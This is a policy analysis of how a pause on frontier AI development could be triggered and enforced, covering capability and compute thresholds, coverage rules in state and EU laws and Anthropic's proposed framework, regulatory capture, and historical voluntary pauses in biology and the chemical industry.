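Developers could instead agree on a fixed capability limit that no model may exceed without safeguards. Each developer would apply the limit to its own models without waiting for the leader to fail a test. OpenAI proposes a series of such limits, based on perplexity and other evaluations.

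Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so a lower number is better. It is hard to compare across companies because their models split text differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 750. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(1000/750), which is 16. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would still need to agree on which passage to test.

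Pachocki, who suggested perplexity as a measure, accepts that its values are hard to compare and that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity would therefore work better as a sign that a model needs thorough testing than as the trigger for a pause.

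### Short regular delays

The calendar can also trigger a delay. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a minimum gap between each developer's frontier releases. The gap would grow by about two weeks with each release, up to a ceiling of, for example, 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so breaches would be easy to spot. Trailing developers might also agree more readily, because two weeks is short compared with the several months by which they lag. If a developer broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again.

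Lengthening the gap between releases delays new capabilities, on average, by less than the time added. Suppose a hypothetical developer, A, improves its models steadily and releases its best one every six weeks. A new capability then waits between zero and six weeks for the next release, or three weeks on average. If the gap doubles to 12 weeks, the average wait rises to six weeks, so the public gets a typical capability only three weeks later.

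A calendar-based rule also would not stop a scheduled release if A discovered a dangerous capability the day before. The LessWrong post concedes that developers would probably still need capability or compute thresholds to decide which releases the rule covers. Short delays could give outside testers regular time to work and let developers practice delaying releases together, but they can't replace a pause that begins when a model fails a test.

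Some proposals call for much longer pauses. Semafor's *View* describes a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development for a couple of years. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue that a global pause on training could last a decade or more if manufacturers stopped making chips suitable for training. Customers could keep using approved models during the pause. Both plans depend on cooperation between governments, whereas a few companies could agree on release dates without it.

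### What the developers stop doing

A pause on release alone is easy to check, but the leading developer can still use the dangerous model internally. Suppose developer A withholds its model for six months and uses it to do research 1.5 times as fast as before. By the end of the pause, A has done research that would previously have taken nine months. Its lead may also grow. If developer B needs two months to build an equally strong model, A does three months' work in that time, measured at its old speed, so its lead grows from two months to three.

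A limit on internal deployment would address this. Amodei's outline for legislation includes one, which would require developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Such a limit is much harder for outsiders to check than a release pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, objects that the company's voluntary version exempts safety work and that the company decides what counts.

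The same difficulty affects any pause that lets safety research continue. Alaga and Schuett concede that some safety techniques also make models more capable. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety research during a pause, and capping any resulting gain in capability. Evaluators embedded in the company could check both limits.

Halting training prevents a developer from enlarging a model it already knows to be dangerous, but it may achieve little if other research continues. Lifland reports that, by his group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but says it will make up only some of the lost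 time. The two claims are compatible because Amodei is describing one model's schedule, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive, which also depends on research outside that training run.

Developers can restrict access to an online service after releasing it, but not to weights that people have downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models at all. To take part and still publish some weights, the hypothetical developer D has to test each model before publication, because a notice from A the following week would come too late.

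A paper explaining how A obtained a capability could shorten every follower's lag. Alaga and Schuett would stop the publication of related research but are less certain about stopping the research itself. An exception for defensive findings would make sense, since software makers need to know which flaws to fix while the model is still unavailable.

### Which models count as similar

Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "similar" to later research, but list architecture (the model's basic design), size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. The choice of criteria determines which of the leader's rivals have to stop.

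Suppose that on 1 January developer A's new model breaks into a simulated company network in 60 of 100 attempts, above the danger threshold of 50. A pauses, and an auditor notifies developers B, C and D. B's newest model succeeds in 25 attempts, C's in 2 and D's in 10. All four models have the same basic design.

| A model is similar if it has | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same basic design as A's | Pauses | Pauses | Pauses |
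| At least half of A's training computing | Pauses | Continues | Continues |
| At least 50 successes | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| At least 20 successes | Pauses | Continues | Continues |

The first definition is too broad, since C would have to withhold a model that succeeds only twice in 100 attempts. Computing power is easier to measure, but a definition based on it leaves out D, which is only four months behind. If a model must succeed 50 times in 100 to count as similar, only A pauses in January, and B can continue until it has built a dangerous model in March. A cut-off of 20 successes makes B stop earlier.

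With this lower cut-off, C may release its current model at once but has to test the next one. D's case is harder because other people can download its model and train it further. A cut-off of 10 for open-weight models would account for that, and D would have to hold back in January too. The best definition of similarity is therefore a result on the test that A failed, with a margin for further progress and a wider margin for open weights. Design and computing still help to decide who should take the test first.

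The number of attempts also affects whether a dangerous model appears safe. If the threshold is five successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of falling below it. If its developer runs three sets of ten and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to 42 per cent. With a single set of 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, the chance is about 2 per cent. Developers should have to fix the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them.

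Small developers may object to the cost. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes David Sacks complaining that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of rules like those in Amodei's plan. He said the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. If a full test cost $2 million per model and C made 20 custom models a year, C would spend $40 million a year on tests, or 40 per cent of its revenue. One test would cost A 0.005 per cent of its revenue.

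A cheap screening test would answer much of this objection. At $20,000 per model, C would spend $400,000 a year on screening and pay for a full test only when the screening found something worrying. A blanket exemption would cost C even less, but according to the same article, safety advocates worry about small models because people can download and customise them until few guardrails remain.

### Freezing followers or letting them catch up

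A pause can freeze every developer at its current level, or it can let followers rise to the highest level the rules still permit. Under a freeze, a hypothetical developer C would stay six months behind the leader, A, throughout the pause. C would have good reason to see this as protecting A's market. If the rules let C catch up with the model A has already released, C gains customers during the pause and has a reason to join.

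But catching up makes the end of the pause more dangerous. After six months, B, C and D could all be just below the danger threshold. If one then left the pause, it might need only weeks to build a dangerous model, whereas a frozen D would still need about four months. A freeze gives more warning, but only if it also stops the followers' development. Under a release pause, they could catch up internally whatever the release rules were.

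A "breakout time" limit, which advocates of an AI pause proposed in September 2026, directly addresses this problem. The term comes from nuclear policy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the limit would depend on how long a capable team would need to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one. Followers could keep advancing until they reached the limit, but a leader already past it would have to go back to less capable models.

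The limit has to be well below the danger threshold because AI models speed up AI research. Suppose that danger begins at 100 points on some scale, and that a team at 60 points gains 2 points a month. For every 10 points gained, its speed rises by half:

| Progress | Speed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 points | 2 points a month | 5 months |
| 70 to 80 points | 3 points a month | 3.3 months |
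| 80 to 90 points | 4.5 points a month | 2.2 months |
| 90 to 100 points | 6.75 points a month | 1.5 months |

Raising the limit from 60 to 80 points halves the distance to danger but cuts the breakout time by more than two-thirds, from 12 months to 3.7.

The September version calls for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the real one is likely to be at least a year. It would lower the limit if someone published a more efficient way to train models. But an outsider can still start from any model they have already downloaded. If D has published a model that is four months from being dangerous, an outsider's breakout time is four months, whatever limit A, B and C accept. Only restrictions on chips could then lengthen it, and these go well beyond a release pause.

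### Ending the pause

Alaga and Schuett suggest that ending a pause should be harder than avoiding one. For example, a hypothetical developer A avoids a pause if its model succeeds in fewer than 50 of 100 simulated attacks. To end a pause, it might have to show that the model's weights are secure against theft and that outside testers who spend a month trying to get around its safeguards succeed fewer than five times.

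This condition affects online services and open-weight models differently. A can leave the dangerous capability in its model and rely on refusals, monitoring and identity checks to prevent customers from using it. Anyone who downloads D's model can remove such safeguards, so D would have to show that the model itself lacks the capability, even after further training, and might have to wait much longer than A.

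Someone also has to decide whether a developer has met the condition. Alaga and Schuett expect that if developers decide for themselves, the others will want to restart before the one whose model failed. A vote among developers would let competitors delay a safe model for commercial reasons. An auditor or regulator is a better choice, provided its decision is final. 80,000 Hours reports that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

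The rules need to specify whether a pause ends or continues if the certifier can't decide. If it ends, developers can wait it out. If it continues, a developer may have to withhold a model indefinitely because nobody knows how to prove that it is safe. A monthly review with published reasons would reduce that risk without giving developers a fixed date to wait for.

A pause agreement also needs to say what happens if an outsider releases first. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A similar clause is reasonable in a pause, because holding back doesn't delay a capability that is already public. But participants would be tempted to exaggerate what the outsider's model can do, so the certifier should test it before any of them resumes releases.

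Suppose B meets the safety condition in April and A in June. If each restarts when it is ready, B can sell a stronger model for two months without competition from A. This rewards B's safety work but punishes A, which found and reported the danger first. A may then test less thoroughly next time. If they restart together, B loses two months of sales because A is slow, but B has a reason to share its safeguards with A. As a compromise, B could wait one month while A tries to adopt B's safeguards.

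A long pause also creates a backlog. If the four invented developers keep working for nine months and then all release in the same week, testers and software makers have to deal with several new models at once, each much stronger than its predecessor. Alaga and Schuett warn of a similar jump if developers keep improving their methods during a pause on large training runs, and say that the restrictions must slow capability research too.

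A minimum gap between releases would spread out the work but not prevent the jump, because each developer would skip its older models and release the newest first. The certifier should therefore approve a particular model, not the developer's whole backlog. A's January model could go on sale once it met the safety condition, but the stronger models A had built since then would need new tests.

### China and false alarms

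In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, and export controls to limit its access to advanced chips. They also thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared their government's reaction. The last reason is unconvincing now that Chinese developers have built strong models. The first reason holds only for pauses much shorter than the American lead.

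Repeated pauses might also make people take warnings less seriously. Alaga and Schuett want a very high danger threshold so that pauses are rare. Even a justified pause can look like a false alarm afterwards, because if it works, no harm occurs. Publishing the test results would help people judge whether the pause was necessary, although the auditor would have to leave out details that could help someone repeat the attack.

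## Deciding which developers are bound

The coverage threshold determines which developers have to observe a pause once the danger threshold has started it. Several laws already contain coverage thresholds for AI developers. These laws mostly require companies to publish and report on their safety work, not to withhold models, but their definitions could also be used for a pause.

### The thresholds in current laws and in Anthropic's proposal

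California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sorts developers by training compute and then by revenue. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started to train one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has some duties, and large ones have more.

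Two other states copied these definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies them from 1 January 2027 to models developed, deployed or operated in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two numbers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and many of its duties begin in 2028.

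The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes two criteria for a US federal law:

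- The developer builds models that need more than 1e25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Reports have differed on whether a developer must meet both criteria or only one. The framework covers developers that "meet both of the following criteria". The confusion may come from the company criterion, which a developer can meet with either enough revenue or enough research spending.

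The table shows how each test applies to the four invented developers. In this example, all four offer their models in the three states and in the EU, and A spends $10 billion a year on research, B $2 billion, C $80 million and D $200 million. The capability row uses results from the invented hacking test described earlier, in which A's model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, B's in 25, C's in 2 and D's in 10.

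| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California): over 1e26 FLOP; fuller duties over $500 million in revenue | Bound, fuller duties | Bound, fuller duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| RAISE Act (New York): same test | Bound, fuller duties | Bound, fuller duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 315 (Illinois): same test | Bound, fuller duties | Bound, fuller duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU AI Act: over 1e25 FLOP | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
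| Anthropic's framework: compute and company criteria | Bound | Bound | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same framework if it said "either" | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Revenue alone: over $500 million | Bound | Bound | Exempt | Exempt |
| Research spending alone: over $1 billion | Bound | Bound | Exempt | Exempt |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Bound | Bound | Exempt | Exempt |
| Capability: 20 successes in 100, or 10 for open weights | Bound | Bound | Exempt | Bound |

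C's largest run used three times as much computing as Anthropic's framework requires, but C meets neither the revenue nor the research budget threshold. C is therefore exempt because the framework requires developers to meet both the computing and financial tests. It would be bound if meeting either test were enough.

D's status affects the length of a pause more than C's does, because binding C adds no delay while D stays outside. Changing "both" to "either" would therefore help only if D also complied.

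### Training compute

Legislators like thresholds based on training compute because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell beforehand if the law will apply to it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A training compute threshold is simple and predictable, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because a developer's records of its training runs are usually private.

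The total includes later training as well as the original run. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could therefore push a model over the threshold after its original training stayed below it. Suppose developer C downloads D's model, which took 8e25 FLOP, and trains it for another 3e25. On a literal reading, the total is 1.1e26, and C becomes a frontier developer without running a large training job itself. A company that only uses or hosts another developer's model, or builds applications on it, is not a frontier developer under New York's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

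A fixed computing threshold goes out of date because more developers cross it as chips get cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a handful of models above 1e26 FLOP today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be well behind the frontier by then. The EU's lower threshold already has this problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were likely to cross it within months.

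Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less computing, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Suppose the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model as strong as A's present one, which took 1e27 FLOP, would need 3.3e26 after one year, 1.1e26 after two and 3.7e25 after three. Early in the third year, a developer could train it without meeting the American definition. The EU's threshold would still cover such a model for about two more years. A fixed threshold can therefore bind too many harmless developers while binding too few dangerous ones.

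Measuring compute also misses distillation, because the total for a new model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. New York's original act, which the governor signed in December 2025, counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, according to Cooley. If D had trained its model on A's outputs, the definition would have applied even though D's training run was smaller. The amendments of March 2026 removed that clause. It would have been one of the most useful parts of the act for a pause, although regulators might have struggled to prove where D's training data came from, since text written by AI models is all over the internet.

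Some drafts measure the cost of computing as well as the amount. New York's original definition required more than 1e26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly requires only one of the two. The difference grows as computing prices fall. If $100 million buys 1e26 operations this year and twice as many in two years, New York's original definition would then exempt every run below 2e26, while the Illinois bill would still bind anyone above 1e26.

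### Revenue and research spending

Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply and, to some extent, how many people use their models, but it is a poor guide to what the models can do. Developer D, a hypothetical company, gives its weights away, so its $300 million in revenue is also a poor guide to how widely people use its model.

The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so they are slow to cover a growing company. Suppose company C trains a model above 1e26 FLOP in 2027 and its revenue rises that year from $100 million to $900 million. The basic duties apply to C at once, but the fuller ones apply only from January 2028. If only large frontier developers had to pause, a pause that began in mid-2027 would not bind C.

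Coverage also depends on whose revenue counts. SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliates, which it defines as companies under common control. A laboratory owned by a retailer with $50 billion in sales would therefore meet the revenue threshold before selling any AI. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, so the same laboratory would not be covered unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. Neither definition counts the revenue of a minority shareholder that lacks control. If a hypothetical developer owned 30 per cent of a small laboratory without controlling it, the laboratory's status would depend on its own revenue.

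A research-spending test catches a developer that raises billions from investors before it has anything to sell, which a revenue test would miss. Both tests become less useful as training gets cheaper, because a developer then needs less money to build a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation, but this doesn't account for falling training costs. A research-spending test would also require accountants to separate AI research from ordinary engineering, and a company spending close to $1 billion would have some freedom in how to do that.

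### Tested capability

A capability test measures what the pause is meant to control, so the test stays useful as training gets cheaper. If a model breaks into a company network in 20 of 100 attempts, the same threshold applies whether its developer spent $1 billion or $1 million training it. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense later, as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls.

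The EU already has a version of this. Its computing threshold only creates a presumption, and according to Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest it with evidence of what its model can do. C could cite its two successes in 100 attempts. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may send its arguments with the notice. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the classification stands.

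The drawback is that nobody knows whether the rule binds a developer until someone has tested its model. A small developer that wants to stay exempt therefore has a good reason not to test. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but somebody must first notice that the model is dangerous. With an open-weight model, they may notice only after publication, when the developer can no longer withhold it.

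Regulators also have to keep capability tests up to date. A test that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones can become so easy that every new model passes. Regulators then have to replace it while developers argue about whether the new test is equivalent. Compute and revenue thresholds need less expert judgement.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A relative threshold avoids choosing a fixed number. For example, a rule could bind any developer whose largest run is at least a tenth of the largest anyone has completed:

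coverage threshold = largest training run ÷ 10

With A at 1e27 FLOP, the threshold is 1e26. It binds A and B, while D, at 8e25, is just below it. As the industry grows, the number of developers bound by this relative threshold should stay roughly stable, whereas a fixed threshold of 1e26 might eventually apply to hundreds of models.

But the threshold also rises when the leader trains a larger model. If A completes a run of 1e28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 1e27 and no longer binds B at 5e26, although B's model is as capable as before. This may be acceptable in a law on transparency at the frontier, but it is a serious flaw in a pause, because the capability a model needs to break into a network does not depend on how much computing A uses. Better training methods make this worse, since B may be able to match last year's frontier with far less than a tenth of the computing used at this year's.

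The threshold also depends on what A does during the pause. If the pause stops large training runs, the threshold stays at 1e26, and D becomes bound once it trains a model with 25 per cent more computing. If the pause stops only release, A can complete a run of 2e27 internally and raise the threshold to 2e26, which would let D more than double its computing and remain exempt. The rule should therefore fix the threshold on the day the pause starts, using the run that produced the dangerous model. It could also cap the threshold at a fixed number of FLOP, so that a larger run by the leading developer never exempts a smaller developer that was already bound.

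Such a rule depends on knowing the size of the leader's run, which A might keep secret. Most legislators have chosen periodic reviews instead. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it cannot change the threshold itself. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself "when necessary", but it has no deadline for doing so. Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to an update, although experts and member governments had urged one. Anthropic's framework proposes a review by a government agency at least once a year.

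The US executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models left the director of the National Security Agency to set the computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring. An official can adjust a threshold faster than a legislature can, but developers cannot plan a training run around the threshold until they know what it is.

### Size thresholds in banking and French labour law

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a warning about exempting medium-sized firms. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which US banks automatically face stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply those standards to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of its rules for them. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank failed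 in March 2023 after a run on its deposits. Regulators judged the danger to the banking system so serious that they guaranteed all of its deposits, even though it had never reached $250 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* found that under the earlier rules the company would have faced the full requirement to hold assets it could sell quickly, and would have been about 9 per cent short of it in December 2022. Stricter rules applied as the company grew, but they were phased in, so its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets.

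The review does not show that stricter thresholds would have saved the bank. It also blamed the bank's managers for neglecting basic risks and its supervisors for acting slowly on the problems they found. Still, the case resembles that of a fast-growing AI developer in one respect. The lighter rules were based on the assumption that a firm of that size could fail without endangering others, which turned out to be wrong.

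French labour law provides evidence on how firms behave near a threshold. Once a firm has 50 employees, it takes on many duties, including setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusual number just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP in the main estimate, which assumes that wages do not fall easily, and 1.3 per cent if wages adjust freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because the rules held back their larger competitors.

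These GDP figures do not apply to AI, since they come from a model of the whole French economy with permanent rules. But AI developers would probably also cluster just below a threshold, perhaps more than French firms do. A growing firm cannot always avoid hiring a fiftieth employee, but an AI developer can plan a training run of 9.9e25 FLOP. A French firm that stops at 49 employees also gives up some production, whereas a developer that stops at 9.9e25 FLOP can keep making its models more capable by improving its methods. A computing threshold could therefore encourage developers to train more efficiently, which would make the threshold obsolete.

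### The dispute over regulatory capture

David Sacks has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking rules that favour large companies, and there is some evidence for this. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and that it intends to put substantial money behind its newer proposals. A company that helps to write a rule can choose tests it already runs and standards it already meets, and its rivals then have to copy its procedures.

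Exempting small companies does not fully stop the rules from favouring large developers, because the exemption ends just as a small company becomes a serious competitor. Suppose the rules cost every covered developer $20 million a year. If a developer already trains models large enough to be covered and its annual revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million, it loses its exemption and spends the entire increase on compliance. The same rules cost the hypothetical developer A 0.05 per cent of its revenue. A pause also helps A, which can keep selling the strongest approved model while a newcomer has to withhold one that might have won over A's customers. A can profit from the rules even if its managers sincerely fear an accident.

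The history of SB 53 gives only mixed support to the charge. According to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. This freed smaller companies from the fuller duties, which a law designed to burden them would not have done. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have fallen mainly on large developers. Neither change looks like an attempt to crush small rivals. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back from supporting stricter legislation in 2023 and 2024 because it might have created pointless compliance work while missing the real risks. His account is consistent with sincere caution, although it comes from the company under suspicion.

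Sacks's concern about small custom models applies more strongly to a test based only on computing. If the computing total includes the original model's training run, a small company that adapts a very large open model could be classed as a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Anthropic's company criterion protects such businesses, so requiring developers to meet both criteria helps to answer the charge that the framework would harm small companies.

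It also draws the opposite complaint, that it exempts small developers whose models could be dangerous. SB 53's findings state that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that such companies may one day build models that pose catastrophic risks. A cyberattack is no less harmful to its victim because the model's developer had only $300 million in revenue. Anthropic's framework would require a regulator to hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standards, but it does not cover D, so D could publish a model as capable as A's without meeting those standards.

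An exemption is also more valuable during a pause, because D can attract investors and engineers as well as customers while A and B hold back, so a law that exempts weak developers helps them become strong. New York's exemption for Empire AI raises a similar problem even though the consortium has no commercial motive, because its public purpose would not make a dangerous model safe to publish.

The complaint about regulatory capture is most convincing for fixed costs such as audits, reports and fees, which weigh more on small companies and often do little to prevent harm from weak models. Exemptions for small companies are hardest to defend when they cover the duty to withhold a model that has failed a dangerous-capability test. A pause can address both concerns by exempting companies below a high revenue threshold from the paperwork, but requiring companies of any size to withhold a dangerous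 model.

### Easing the burden on small developers

Later start dates give a growing company time to prepare. Under Illinois's SB 315, as engrossed, annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The ozone treaty gave developing countries a longer grace period for a similar reason.

A grace period leaves a gap in protection. If a pause gave new participants 90 days before they had to withhold anything, C could release a dangerous model on its first day above the threshold. A grace period should therefore apply to audits and reports, but never to the duty to withhold. Delaying a requirement also carries a political risk, because lawmakers can remove it before it takes effect. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, audits were to start only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.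 Lawmakers then deleted the audit requirement.

Paid-for testing removes the expense without removing the duty. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Suppose 50 full tests cost $2 million each, and the four invented developers share the $100 million in proportion to revenue:

| Invented developer | Annual revenue | Share of testing costs |
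|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $88.1 million |
| B | $5 billion | $11 million |
| C | $100 million | $220,000 |
| D | $300 million | $660,000 |

Each pays about 0.22 per cent of its revenue. New York already charges only large frontier developers for the cost of administering its act, so C would pay nothing there.

Free tests can still be slow. If the evaluators can complete ten full tests a month and 30 models need one, the last developer in the queue waits three months. That delay could hurt C more than the fee would have. The evaluators would also depend on A for most of their income, so a dispute with A could threaten the fund. A compulsory levy collected by the government would be safer than voluntary contributions, because A could not stop paying after an unwelcome result. The framework also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, which would keep A from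 choosing a friendly one.

Duties that apply only from a set capability level come closest to answering both complaints. Every developer above a low computing threshold, such as the EU's 1e25 FLOP, would run the cheap screening test described earlier, and only those whose models came close to the danger threshold would have further duties. All four invented developers would have to screen their models, but C could still release its current model.

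This arrangement relies heavily on the screening test. If the test misses a dangerous model, no other duty applies to its developer. The computing threshold for screening would also have to fall as training became cheaper, and each reduction would bring in companies that have never dealt with a regulator.

Open weights make it harder to decide who must screen a model. D may test its model and find it safe to publish, and a customer may then train it past the danger threshold. The rule could require D to allow for such changes in its own test, but that might prevent D from publishing useful models. Or it could require the customer to test the modified version, but then a firm with ten employees and no safety staff might have to join a pause alongside A.

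## Pauses that rest on voluntary compliance

Without a law, a developer follows a pause only if its managers choose to, perhaps because they fear an accident or expect rivals to pause too. Biologists, chemical companies and nuclear operators have all tried voluntary restraint, with different results, and the differences suggest when AI developers might comply.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would have put DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody could punish a laboratory that carried on, but Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere had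 complied.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Few laboratories had mastered the technique in 1974, and the people who called for the pause were among those who would have done the experiments. Berg had already put off one of his own experiments. The letter had also proposed the meeting, so researchers could expect the pause to end.

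In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, but a company that took no NIH money faced no such penalty. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, had opened two months earlier. Drug companies said they would broadly follow the guidelines, though they objected to a ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures and to revealing their commercial plans. Congress debated bills that would have bound companies by law but passed none. In 1980 the NIH settled for a procedure that let companies submit their work for review voluntarily.

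Competition strained compliance even among scientists covered by the NIH rules. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu. By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, the two men and 37 other flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed the risks. They later extended the pause, then ended it on 23 January 2013, but asked laboratories in the United States and US-funded laboratories abroad to wait until the US government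 had set its conditions, which it did in February.

No breach came to light. The field was small, and most of its laboratories depended on governments that could have imposed a longer pause. The US government imposed one in October 2014, when it began a three-year halt on new funding for research expected to make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.

The people who called the H5N1 pause also gave up little by it. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their main experiments beforehand and published them while the pause was in force. An AI company that withholds a finished model gives up sales, which no flu laboratory had to do. The biological cases therefore suggest that a group can keep to a voluntary pause for several months when it is small, a public funder is watching, and nobody has a product waiting. Of these conditions, only the small size of the group is likely to hold among leading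 AI developers.

### The chemical and nuclear industries

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Canadian producers responded in 1985 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1988. Every member of the association had to take part, but many smaller producers did not belong to it. Members reported on their own progress, and the programme set no explicit penalty for falling short.

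Responsible Care has lasted for decades, but its early results were poor. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with those expected for its size and type. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

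A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013), estimated that plants whose owners took part increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. A company could benefit from the programme's good reputation whether or not it spent money on cleaner production. The association's successor has since required outside audits.

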